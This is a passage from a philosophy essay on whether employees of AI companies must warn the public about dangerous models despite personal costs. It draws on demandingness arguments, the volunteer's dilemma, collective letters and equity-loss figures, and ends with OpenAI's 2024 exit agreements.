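Kagan's main objection is that the permission would excuse far worse things than silence. The test compares the agent's loss with other people's loss in the same way whether she causes their loss or merely fails to prevent it. If a man may keep $10,000 rather than save a stranger, it seems he may also kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000, since in each case he is $10,000 better off and someone else is dead.

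Similarly, suppose one engineer at an AI company says nothing about a failed safety test because reporting it would cost her $10 million in shares, and another falsifies the test because he will gain $10 million if the release goes ahead. If their losses and the harm to the public are the same in both cases, any M that permits her silence also permits his fraud.

In an essay he added to a later edition of his book, Scheffler replies that the costs in Kagan's example are not equal. Giving up money one has usually hurts more than doing without money one never had, and a man who kills his uncle may also have to live with fear, self-loathing and prison. The man therefore loses much less by not killing his uncle than by giving away $10,000 of his own.

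This helps with ordinary people but less with someone who has no conscience and won't be caught. Scheffler replies that a world where people routinely killed for profit would be far worse than one where they only failed to give to strangers. But he admits that no single killing has such terrible consequences, and his test applies to single acts.

He also suggests simply letting people favour themselves only if they don't harm others in doing so. Rules against harming are easier to teach and follow than requirements to prevent harm, and they fit our ordinary sense of what we are responsible for. Scheffler thinks this argument has considerable force, though he mainly wants to show that someone could consistently hold such a view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that the permission needs to come with duties not to harm, but adds that anyone who thinks a person's own losses can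 outweigh a duty to help has to explain why they can't also outweigh a duty not to harm.

Philosophers disagree about that, but few would permit the second engineer to falsify a test to get rich. On the amended view, an employee can therefore give her own losses extra weight when deciding whether to speak up. She can't do so when her manager asks her to sign a false safety report, even though she may lose just as much by refusing as by speaking up.

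The amended view's implications are less clear for an employee who helped create the danger and now says nothing. Like the baker with glass in his flour, Ana has already helped endanger people, so calling her silence a mere failure to help them seems too generous. She may therefore have less right than an uninvolved colleague to multiply her losses by M.

### A warning needed once in a career

Saving one child from drowning in a pond is not very demanding. But suppose the rescuer keeps finding more children in other ponds. If each rescue takes him an hour and he judges each one on its own, he will have to go on rescuing children for the rest of his life.

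Garrett Cullity distinguishes two approaches to such a series. According to a review of his book *The Moral Demands of Affluence* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, an iterative approach treats each threatened life as though it were the first, while an aggregative approach limits what someone must do based on her total sacrifice so far. Cullity rejects the iterative approach. In his summary of the chapter *Requirement* (2004), he says that some personal spending is morally defensible and some is not, and describes the resulting view as not puritanical but still demanding.

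Most employees will face a decision like Ana's at most once. If Ana has never had to make a large sacrifice before, her running total starts at zero, and both approaches consider only the sacrifice this warning would require. The aggregative approach therefore gives her little relief. Someone asked to give $1,000 to charity can reasonably worry about being asked again tomorrow, but Ana doesn't have that reason to object, because she can live as she likes after giving her warning.

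But even a single sacrifice can take over someone's life. If Chen has to leave the country, he may lose his home and his profession, and his child may have to change schools and languages. He would get little comfort from knowing that he won't be morally required to make such a sacrifice again.

A warning may also lead to a series of sacrifices. Ben might begin with a confidential report. Then an investigator asks him to testify, a journalist asks him to confirm the story, and the company sues him. Suppose that at each step he loses 1 year of good life and does 60 years' worth of good. With M at 50, he must take every step if he judges them separately. After five steps he has lost 5 years, which he might never have agreed to if he had foreseen it.

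If M stays the same, Ben must still take all five steps even when his losses are added together. He loses 5 years in total and does 300 years' worth of good, which is more than 50 × 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point in general terms and considers two remedies. The first limits the total sacrifice that morality can require over a lifetime, but someone who had reached the limit wouldn't have to spend even a dollar to save a drowning child. The second lets the multiplier rise as the total loss grows. If Ben's M has risen to 70 by the fifth step, he may refuse that step, because the 60 years' worth of good it would do is less than 70 × 1. He would still have to make a two-minute phone call to save someone's life.

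The aggregative approach with a rising multiplier seems to fit warnings better. It lets Ben judge the whole ordeal, including the later steps he can foresee, rather than only the next request. It also counts the earlier loss of an engineer who gave up a job by speaking up at a previous company. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who has repeatedly and wrongly put herself first may have to accept a greater sacrifice now, so an employee who has kept quiet about several earlier dangers can't use her savings as a reason to keep quiet again.

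### The losses of people nobody warns

The demandingness objection concerns the losses of the person who has to help. In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel asks why we should ignore the person who needs the help. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Most people think requiring Joe to give up a kidney would be too demanding, but a morality that lets him refuse leaves Sally to die. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* explains that, from Sally's perspective, the supposedly milder theory is the more demanding one, because death is worse than living with one kidney.

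The same is true of warnings. In the invented example, Ana would lose 2 years of good life by speaking, while others would lose 300 if she kept quiet. If only the size of the loss mattered, the public would have a much stronger complaint about her silence than she would about a duty to speak. The philosophy blog post *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016) takes up Sobel's argument and describes the objection that consequentialism is too demanding as odd, because so-called moderate views impose far greater losses on the worst-off than consequentialism imposes on the wealthy.

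Sobel concludes that the objection can't be a fundamental reason to reject consequentialism. It works only if we already believe that a loss that morality requires someone to accept matters more than an equal loss that it allows someone else to suffer. That belief may be correct, but the size of Joe's loss doesn't prove it.

One could reply that demandingness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, covers only losses to the person who has the duty. Sobel answers that even if we reserve the word "demand" for those losses, we still have to explain why they matter more than Sally's.

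The philosopher Fiona Woollard tries to provide that explanation in a reply that Sobel discusses in his later paper. She argues that morality should be something people can reasonably be expected to choose to follow. Joe has to decide whether to go into surgery, whereas Sally isn't choosing anything, so the size of his loss matters in a way that hers does not. Similarly, Chen is the one who has to decide whether to call the regulator, and we might doubt that we can reasonably expect him to do it.

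Sobel isn't satisfied, because what we can reasonably expect of people depends on what they have reason to do, and they may have strong reasons to help strangers in desperate need. He adds that morality forbids a woman to steal someone else's kidney, even to save her own life. If she must accept death, while a much smaller loss excuses Joe from giving his kidney away, the difference comes from a prior belief that harming people is worse than failing to help them, not from the size of their losses. Woollard's *Dimensions of Demandingness* accepts that we treat different kinds of costs differently, but argues that we can explain each kind of case by recognising that a theory can be too demanding in more than one way.

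Woollard's reply explains why Chen's decision deserves sympathy, but Sobel is right that the size of Chen's loss alone can't settle the matter. An employee who appeals to her losses must also explain why they count for more than the larger losses of strangers. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) notes that the demandingness objection often comes with another complaint, that consequentialism makes us as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we bring about. The accountant who merely overheard the test result can make that complaint more easily than the engineer who trained the model.

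### No duty, an outweighed duty or an excuse

People who sympathise with Chen may say that nobody could blame him for keeping quiet. That could mean that his losses cancel his duty to warn, outweigh it, or only excuse him for failing to fulfil it.

An employee's losses would cancel his duty to warn if there were an upper limit on the sacrifice morality can require and his losses exceeded it. He would then have no obligation to warn, however dangerous the model was.

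Under Scheffler's test, Chen may stay silent if his losses outweigh the duty, but only because the danger isn't great enough to justify what he would suffer. He might have to warn if the model were ten times as dangerous, or if something reduced his losses. Even if he may stay silent, the duty still has some force. He ought to look for a safer way to warn, perhaps by asking an immigration lawyer what would happen if he contacted a regulator, and to reconsider when his green card arrives.

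If the losses an employee would suffer by speaking excuse his silence but don't justify it, he still should have spoken. He owes the people the model hurts at least an honest account of what he knew, even if they should blame him less than someone who kept quiet to afford luxuries. Some consequentialists answer the demandingness objection similarly, saying that a person who fails to do the most good acts wrongly but isn't always to blame. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, their opponents can reply that the objection was about what people have to do, not whom to blame.

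The defence of duress in criminal law is a model for this kind of excuse. Suppose robbers seize a bank manager's daughter and threaten to kill her unless he opens the vault. If he opens it, a court may acquit him of helping them because a reasonably firm person would have given in too. In England and most of the United States, the defence generally requires a threat of death or serious injury to the defendant or someone like a close relative, and no safe way to escape it. Lawyers usually classify duress as an excuse, although one can also hold, as Bruno's argument suggests, that a severe enough threat makes the act permissible.

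The comparison partly fits Chen's case. If his manager threatens to fire him for talking, knowing that Chen's family would then have to leave, the threat would frighten most sensible people into silence. Just as we blame the robbers for what the bank manager did, we can put much of the blame for Chen's silence on the company.

But a court wouldn't accept the loss of a job, a fortune or a visa as duress. Contract law recognises economic duress, but only to let people out of agreements they signed under pressure, not to excuse them for leaving strangers in danger. A criminal court usually has to accept or reject the defence, whereas morally we can excuse Chen a great deal, Ben somewhat and Ana very little.

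Duress also requires someone to make a threat, and an employee can face a huge loss without one. If Ana's shares would collapse because investors learned the truth about the model, nobody is coercing her; she prefers their price while the danger is secret. That loss may still be worth weighing, but she can't blame her silence on someone who threatened her.

The law is also stricter when lives are at stake. English courts don't accept duress as a defence to murder, even from someone who killed to save his own life, and many American states have a similar rule. Staying silent isn't murder, and the law seldom punishes people for failing to warn. But the rule reflects the plausible idea that even a terrible threat excuses less when giving in to it will lead to other people's deaths.

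An excuse based on a threat also lasts no longer than the threat. The bank manager has to call the police once his daughter is safe. If Chen gets his green card while people are still using the dangerous model, his fear of deportation may excuse his silence up to then, but it can't excuse staying quiet any longer.

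## Uncertain success and silent colleagues

An employee who keeps quiet may say that nobody would listen or that a colleague is bound to speak, without mentioning what she would lose by speaking. Either claim could be true, and both affect how much the duty can require her to sacrifice, because a warning protects people only if it changes what happens.

### The chance that a warning works

Kagan's version of Scheffler's test compares the good a sacrifice does with the agent's loss, C, times the multiplier M. For a warning that might fail, we can replace the good with p × H, where H is the harm at stake and p is the probability that this warning prevents it. The employee must warn if p × H is greater than M × C.

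The relevant probability, p, is how much her warning raises the chance of averting the disaster. If that chance is 40 percent without her warning and 45 percent with it, p is 5 percent. If the warning could also do harm, perhaps by setting off a false alarm that makes officials ignore the next warning, we have to subtract that harm.

Suppose Ana's evidence suggests a 1 percent chance that the new model will lead to a disaster that kills 100,000 people. Suppose she also thinks a public statement has a 2 percent chance of making the company fix the model when it otherwise wouldn't. Her statement then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing the disaster (2 percent of 1 percent). She would almost certainly give up $19 million of her $20 million and prevent nothing. But a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving 100,000 people saves 20 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US government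 agencies have used to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost, that is worth $200 million, more than ten times her loss. Even if the chance of preventing the disaster were only 1 in 50,000, the expected benefit would be $20 million, still slightly more than she would lose.

That comparison gives Ana's interests no extra weight. If M were 11, she could keep quiet, since 11 × $19 million is more than $200 million. But counting in dollars exaggerates her loss, which the earlier example equated with losing 2 years of good life. If each of the 20 people would have lived another 40 years, her statement is worth 800 years of life, and she may refuse only if M is at least 400. At that value, the man may also let the child drown.

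De George would say Ana has no duty to go public, because his fifth condition requires strong evidence that doing so will prevent the harm, and a 1 in 5,000 chance falls far short of that. The advantage of his condition is that nobody has to ruin herself for a small chance of success. But the condition is the same whether the danger threatens one person or a million, and a small chance of saving a million people is surely worth more than the same chance of saving one.

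In practice an employee can't estimate p with much confidence. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's posts about why he left Anthropic reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) credits the resignation with setting off a new push for AI reform, though Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that it was "orchestrated". Coxon could hardly have counted on this response, and reaching 100 million people doesn't by itself make a model safer. His case is also a poor guide to the average warning, because warnings that get no attention don't make the news.

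### Very small probabilities

Multiplying a probability by a harm can lead to extreme conclusions when the harm is large enough. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction saves 8 lives on average, worth $80 million at the same rate. Ana would therefore have to give up her fortune for that chance if her interests got no extra weight. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An employee who shares that belief could always tell herself that some desperate gesture has a one-in-a-billion chance of helping, and the calculation would seem to require her to make one such gesture after another.

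Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a reward from another dimension. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a minuscule chance of it seems worth the money, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, since that was about a healthy middle-aged man's chance of dying within the day, a risk such men don't worry about. Ana's 1 in 5,000 is just above this threshold, but the rule gives bad results when many people face the same choice. If 100,000 people could each do something with an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of stopping a disaster, and all of them ignored that chance as too small, they would fail to stop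 a disaster that they would almost certainly have stopped if they had all acted.

Other philosophers accept the extreme conclusion because rejecting it is also awkward. Most people would rather have a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000 people than save one person for certain. They would presumably also prefer a 25 percent chance of saving a million to a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000. If it is always better to halve the probability and multiply the lives by a thousand, then after thirty steps we prefer a less than one-in-a-billion chance of saving an enormous number of people to saving one person for certain. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain which step to reject and why.

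A third response is to ask where the probability came from. The mugger's rests only on his word, and he can raise the reward as quickly as Pascal lowers the odds. Ana estimates hers from a test result, a release date and what she knows of how her managers and regulators behave. People often act on smaller probabilities than hers. Fastening a seat belt is worth the second it takes, even though the chance of dying in a crash on any one car journey is far below one in a million.

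I think this third response is the most useful for employees, though it doesn't solve the general puzzle. Someone with only a hunch could be wrong about p by a factor of a thousand. She also can't rule out an equally tiny chance that her warning backfires, for example by handing the lead to a more reckless company. If she can't tell whether speaking would do more good than harm, the size of the possible disaster is no reason for her to lose her home by speaking. But Ana has a document showing that managers hid a dangerous result, so she can at least tell whether her evidence favors speaking.

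### The volunteer's dilemma

When Ana has colleagues who could give the same warning, p is lower, because she makes no difference if one of them would have spoken anyway. How much lower depends on how likely they are to speak, and each may be waiting for the others.

In 1985 the German sociologist Andreas Diekmann published a model of this situation, the volunteer's dilemma. *Let George Do It* introduces it with a hazard that any of several people could report. A single call protects everyone, but if they all expect someone else to call, nobody does. In the model, n witnesses each decide whether to act without knowing what the others will do. If at least one acts, every witness gets a benefit b, and each one who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, they all get nothing.

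A witness who acts gets b − c, while one who stays silent gets b if someone else acts and nothing otherwise. Each witness therefore prefers to stay silent if she is sure someone else will act, and to act if she is sure nobody else will. There are n equilibria in which one witness acts and the others rely on her, but the model doesn't determine which witness acts, and each would prefer it to be someone else.

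If the witnesses are all alike and can't talk, game theorists usually look at the symmetric equilibrium, in which each stays silent with the same probability, q. The witnesses will only randomise like this if acting and staying silent are equally good for them. The chance that all the others stay silent is q^(n−1), so the condition is

b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1)).

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so each witness stays silent with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody acts is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). When the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the results are:

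| Witnesses | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| 100 | 98% | 20% |

A danger that ten people know about is thus about four times as likely to stay secret as one that two people know about. For any one witness, the chance that all the others stay silent is 20 percent in every row. For nobody to act, she must stay silent too, which is more likely when there are more witnesses. If the personal sacrifice were a tenth of the benefit instead of a fifth, the chance that all ten witnesses stay silent would fall from 17 percent to 8 percent.

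*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) proves that the chance of nobody acting rises with the number of witnesses even when only one of those who volunteer has to make the sacrifice. A journalist might hear from several employees, for instance, and need only one of them to go on the record.

In the model, all witnesses have the same costs and benefits and care only about their own payoffs, so none feels guilty about staying silent or proud of having spoken. Taken literally, it is a strange model of whistleblowing, because Ana's own share of the benefit from a safer AI model is surely worth less to her than $19 million. If c is greater than b, a selfish witness never acts, whatever she expects of her colleagues. People like Ana face the dilemma only if b includes how much they care about the public's safety. But even conscientious people can face it if they want somebody to give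 the warning and would rather it were someone else. In Diekmann's experiments, people volunteered more often than the equilibrium predicts, though less often in larger groups.

The model gives a rough idea of how far Ana can rely on her colleagues, though it predicts what people will do and doesn't settle what they ought to do. Suppose she is one of ten witnesses who behave as in the table. There is a 20 percent chance that the other nine all stay silent, so if one warning is as good as ten, her statement makes a difference only a fifth as often as it would if she were the only witness. The expected number of lives she saves falls from 20 to 4. Those 4 are worth $40 million, which is still about twice what she would lose. If the release is tomorrow and nobody has spoken, she can no longer assume that anyone will, and the expected number rises back towards 20.

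### When others don't do their share

Even if Ana accepts that sum, she might say that it is unfair. All ten witnesses have a duty to warn, and she would be taking on the shares of nine people who ignored their duty. The philosopher Liam Murphy's view supports her. According to *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008), he holds that each of us must do what would be our fair share if everyone complied, but need not do more.

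With charity, this view limits what a person owes but still requires her to give something. If ending a famine would take $100 from every well-off person, she owes $100 even when nobody else pays, and her $100 still feeds someone. A warning is harder to divide. Suppose each of the ten would lose $5 million by going public alone, but only $500,000 by going public together, because the company can't replace its whole testing team at once. If nine of them keep quiet, the tenth would have to give up ten times her fair share to go public, so on Murphy's view she may keep quiet too. She might still owe an anonymous tip that costs her less than $500,000. But if only a public statement would work, she has no duty to warn because the other nine failed to do theirs, and the public gets no warning.

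*Fair shares and others' responsibilities* objects that people in desperate need shouldn't have to suffer for others' moral failings either, and that they would suffer far more than the helper. When some people don't do their part, someone has to bear the consequences, and it is hard to see why the victims should.

Anja Karnein, another philosopher, agrees with Murphy that it is unfair to have to do other people's share, and accepts that the people who shirked remain responsible for it. But she argues that there can be a duty to take up the slack, because what we owe to people in need is separate from how we stand towards others who should be helping. If two strangers see two children drowning and one stranger walks away, the other has every right to be angry with him, but she can't refuse to save the second child because of it.

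Much of this debate concerns refugees. Zofia Stemplowska, a political theorist, defends what she calls the responsive view, that countries have an enforceable duty to do their fair share and, under certain conditions, to take up the slack left by others. The political philosopher David Miller thinks that doing more than one's share is only a humanitarian obligation, which nobody may enforce. For Ana, the two views differ on whether someone could rightly penalise her for staying silent, perhaps through a law or a professional body. Even on Miller's view, she may be morally required to speak.

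The same argument arises over climate change, where some countries cut their emissions and others don't. *Stepping in for the Polluters?* (2011) concedes that it is unfair to make the willing countries do extra, but argues that they have a pro tanto reason to do it anyway, because dangerous climate change violates human rights. Finley, writing about rescues, adds that people who don't do their share are unfair to those who make up for it. If Ana speaks and the others stay silent and rely on her, she has a complaint against them, and they may owe her some of what she lost.

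Karnein seems right to separate the two relationships in the case of warnings. People whom a dangerous model might kill have no part in the arrangements among the company's staff, so Ana's quarrel with her colleagues doesn't justify leaving those people unwarned. But the loss she would actually suffer by speaking alone still counts in the cost test, with whatever extra weight M allows, and a large enough loss can excuse her from taking up the slack, just as it could if she were the only witness.

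### Ana, Ben or Chen first

If one public statement is enough, the three colleagues need to decide who should make it. Ana would lose the equivalent of 2 years of good life by speaking, Ben 3 and Chen 10. Suppose the harm at stake comes to 30,000 years, and a statement from Ben or Chen has a 1 percent chance of averting it, while one from Ana has a 2 percent chance because reporters and officials take a senior researcher more seriously. Ana should then go first, because her statement would avert an expected 300 years of harm for each year she loses, compared with 100 for Ben's and 30 for Chen's.

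She may think this unfair, because she would lose by far the most money. But to share the burden fairly, the three should compare how the losses would affect their lives. She has probably also contributed more to the model than Ben, the newcomer.

If Ana and then Ben refuse to speak, only Chen is left to warn the public. Their silence makes his statement matter more, but it doesn't change what speaking would do to his family, so whether he may still refuse depends on M, as before. In the meantime, he could also do something less dangerous, such as giving Ana the documents or privately confirming her account to a regulator.

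People don't reliably follow this order. Myatt and Wallace's *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma* shows that when some players would lose more than others by volunteering, the one who volunteers isn't always the one who would lose least. In an office where everyone knows that Chen is the conscientious one, Ana may leave the warning to him even if she would lose less by giving it.

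There can also be good reasons for a newcomer to speak first. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after only four months, before any of his equity there had vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, which made him harder to dismiss as a salesman. He did still have equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then replied in public that Coxon was correct. If Ben went first and Ana confirmed what he said the same afternoon, they might do more good than either could alone.

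This is much easier if the three talk to each other. Diekmann concluded that his game has a definite rational solution only when the players can communicate freely. Ana, Ben and Chen could agree on who will speak and what the others will do for that person, or they could all sign the same statement.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the same statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

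SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324 in early August. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes figures from the evening of the first day of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that was about 10 percent of Anthropic, 3 percent of OpenAI and 2 percent of the Google group.

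Nearly all the prominent signatories appeared under their own names, most with job titles. One OpenAI employee appeared as roon, his online pseudonym, but he said he had signed with his real name and the organisers preferred the pseudonym. By contrast, several of the thirteen signatories of the 2024 *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* withheld their names.

News coverage of the letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed, did not describe any company punishing a signatory. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing". The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said he believed OpenAI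 had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their own letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside their jobs and describe former colleagues who are now afraid to speak. They mention the petition with pride but don't say it had anything to do with their dismissal.

The signatories may have been safe because there were so many of them, and theory gives this some support. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) changes Diekmann's model so that each volunteer's sacrifice shrinks exponentially as more people volunteer. If the sacrifice is small enough to begin with, a larger group can be more likely to act than a smaller one, whereas in the original model it is less likely. A joint letter also lets worried employees find out how many others share their worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company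 Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

But *Pacing the Frontier* is a weak test of safety in numbers, because signing it might have been safe for one person acting alone. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her chief executive. The companies also had their own reasons to want the letter. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down by itself, because it would fall behind less careful rivals. Government-backed rules would solve that problem for all of them.

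Employees have also acted together against their managers' wishes. In May 2026, OpenAI staff pressed the company's global affairs chief about its links to Leading the Future, a political fund that had received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes the meeting as tense, and on June 1 the company published a post distancing itself from the fund. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the employees with the change. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI also signed a letter urging their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. These cases are better evidence that a group can oppose its employer and sometimes win. But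 both disputes were over company policy, and employees could take part without revealing a secret.

Thousands of people can support a policy, but perhaps only six have seen a failed test that revealed a specific danger, and a company can dismiss six people much more easily than 1,300. Those six would also have to reveal confidential facts, which could break their contracts even if they all signed. OpenAI accused its three researchers of breaking its rules on sensitive information, which cover this kind of disclosure. A petition that contains no confidential information gives a company no grounds for that accusation.

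Large groups also tend to agree on milder words. thezvi thinks the letter was about as blunt as it could be without losing signatures, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, complained that it was "softpedaling". Mild words are fine for a request to start building tools, but they would be much less useful to a regulator who needs to know before a Friday release which model failed which test.

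So an employee at Ana's company has good reason to sign a letter like *Pacing the Frontier*, since signing requires little sacrifice and may do some good. But signing it wouldn't reveal the hidden test. If Ana, Ben and Chen want to protect each other by acting as a larger group, they need to find the few other people who saw the result and persuade them to sign a statement of the facts.

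## Losing equity: how large a loss it is

In the cost test, Ana's loss was 2 years of good life and Chen's was 10, but those numbers were invented. A real employee has to estimate her own loss, and at a leading AI company equity may be a large part of it. Equity is hard to value because some of the shares may not be hers yet, she may be unable to sell the ones that are, and the price can fall by a fifth in two days.

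### How employees receive equity

AI companies pay equity in several forms. A stock option lets an employee buy a share at a set price, so an option to buy an $80 share for $3 is worth about $77. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give her a free share once she has worked at the company long enough. OpenAI has also used profit participation units, which The Information described in 2023 as essentially rights to the company's future profits. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a proposed US law, says OpenAI pays its staff partly in these units and partly in RSUs.

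OpenAI cut the usual one-year wait before any equity vests to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was eliminating the wait, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). An OpenAI executive told staff that the company wanted to encourage new employees to take risks. Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer.

Ben's company still has a waiting period, so if it fires him in his fourth month, he leaves with no equity. Without the wait, he would keep the twelfth of his four-year grant that he had already earned.

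### Selling the shares

OpenAI has occasionally let outside investors buy shares from its employees. In 2025, current and former staff could take part if they had spent at least two years at the company (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder reports that OpenAI raised the limit from $10 million to $30 million per person that autumn, and that about 75 people sold the maximum. OpenAI can't easily take that money back in a dispute. Employees who joined too late to qualify can sell only if OpenAI holds another sale and lets them take part.

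OpenAI has not yet listed on a stock exchange. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed for a listing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). In August its finance chief told staff that it would go public in 2027 or sooner, as reported in Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). By 1 December it expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had also lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

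Anthropic (2026) priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, with trading to begin the next day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed on the second day at $88.30. Without anyone having issued a public warning, an employee with 100,000 shares lost $2.32 million on paper over those two days of trading.

Many Anthropic employees couldn't have sold their shares at the opening price. Companies that go public usually impose a lock-up, a period in which insiders may not sell. According to MarketWatch, staff, former staff, consultants and directors, excluding the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Four more batches, each of 303 or 353 million shares, are released from the lock-up between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion shares after the company publishes its annual results.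 An employee who resigns in protest in early December may own shares with a public price but still have to wait months for the cash.

### How much equity employees have

*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) reported that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity when the company went public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) derives that figure from the company's prospectus, which lists options on about 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units (RSUs) for another 1.03 billion. At $83 a share, they come to $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee.

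That average is a poor guide to what any one person has. The prospectus doesn't say how the company divided the awards, and a few early employees may hold a large part of them. Staff also have to pay tax, and an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options. None of the RSUs had vested, so more than a third of the $232.5 billion was pay for work that employees still had to do. But the total leaves out any shares they owned outright.

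Figures for yearly pay are much lower. Gitau and colleagues put the median total pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity, or $245,000 to $317,000 a year. These figures come from Levels.fyi, a website where people report their own pay, so they cover only those who chose to report it. They may also be too low for senior staff. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that in August 2026 Anthropic was offering staff software engineers, a senior grade, base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 before any equity.

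OpenAI's equity pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). A few enormous awards can raise an average a lot while hardly affecting a median, so this average doesn't show that OpenAI pays five times as much as Anthropic.

A few hundred thousand dollars of equity a year can become a fortune if the company grows quickly. Companies usually set an option's exercise price close to their estimate of a share's value on the day they grant the option. Anthropic's options had an average exercise price of $2.91, and the shares sold for $83 at the listing, more than 28 times as much. Ana's $20 million is invented, but at $83 a share it would take only about 241,000 shares, a believable number for a senior researcher who joined early.

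### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented case of an employee risking his equity to speak is Daniel Kokotajlo's. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced on LessWrong, an online forum, that he had resigned. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes what happened next.

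OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company, do anything that might harm its finances or reputation, or even mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity. Some had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Companies commonly offer departing staff extra money to sign such a contract, but OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that employees had already earned.

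Kokotajlo refused to sign. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong that the equity he had given up was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He risked this money to be free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing its secrets.

He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in the future but wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a bit. When another user thanked him for his sacrifice, he replied that he didn't know whether it had been worth it.

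Other users took up that doubt. One asked whether he might have done more good by signing, keeping the money and giving it away. Another thought that someone who had signed such an agreement with a leading AI company shouldn't hold a senior position in AI safety, so Kokotajlo's freedom to speak was worth more than the money. They disagreed about how much good his refusal did, not how much he lost by it. If he would have given all the money to charity, the loss fell mainly on the people the charity would have helped.

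On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms of the agreement on the news site Vox. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI had known about them, because the people who signed couldn't mention them. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the terms and said he "did not know this was happening". Documents that Vox obtained a few days later suggest that he did know. Gizmodo reported that he and other executives had signed papers containing the terms.

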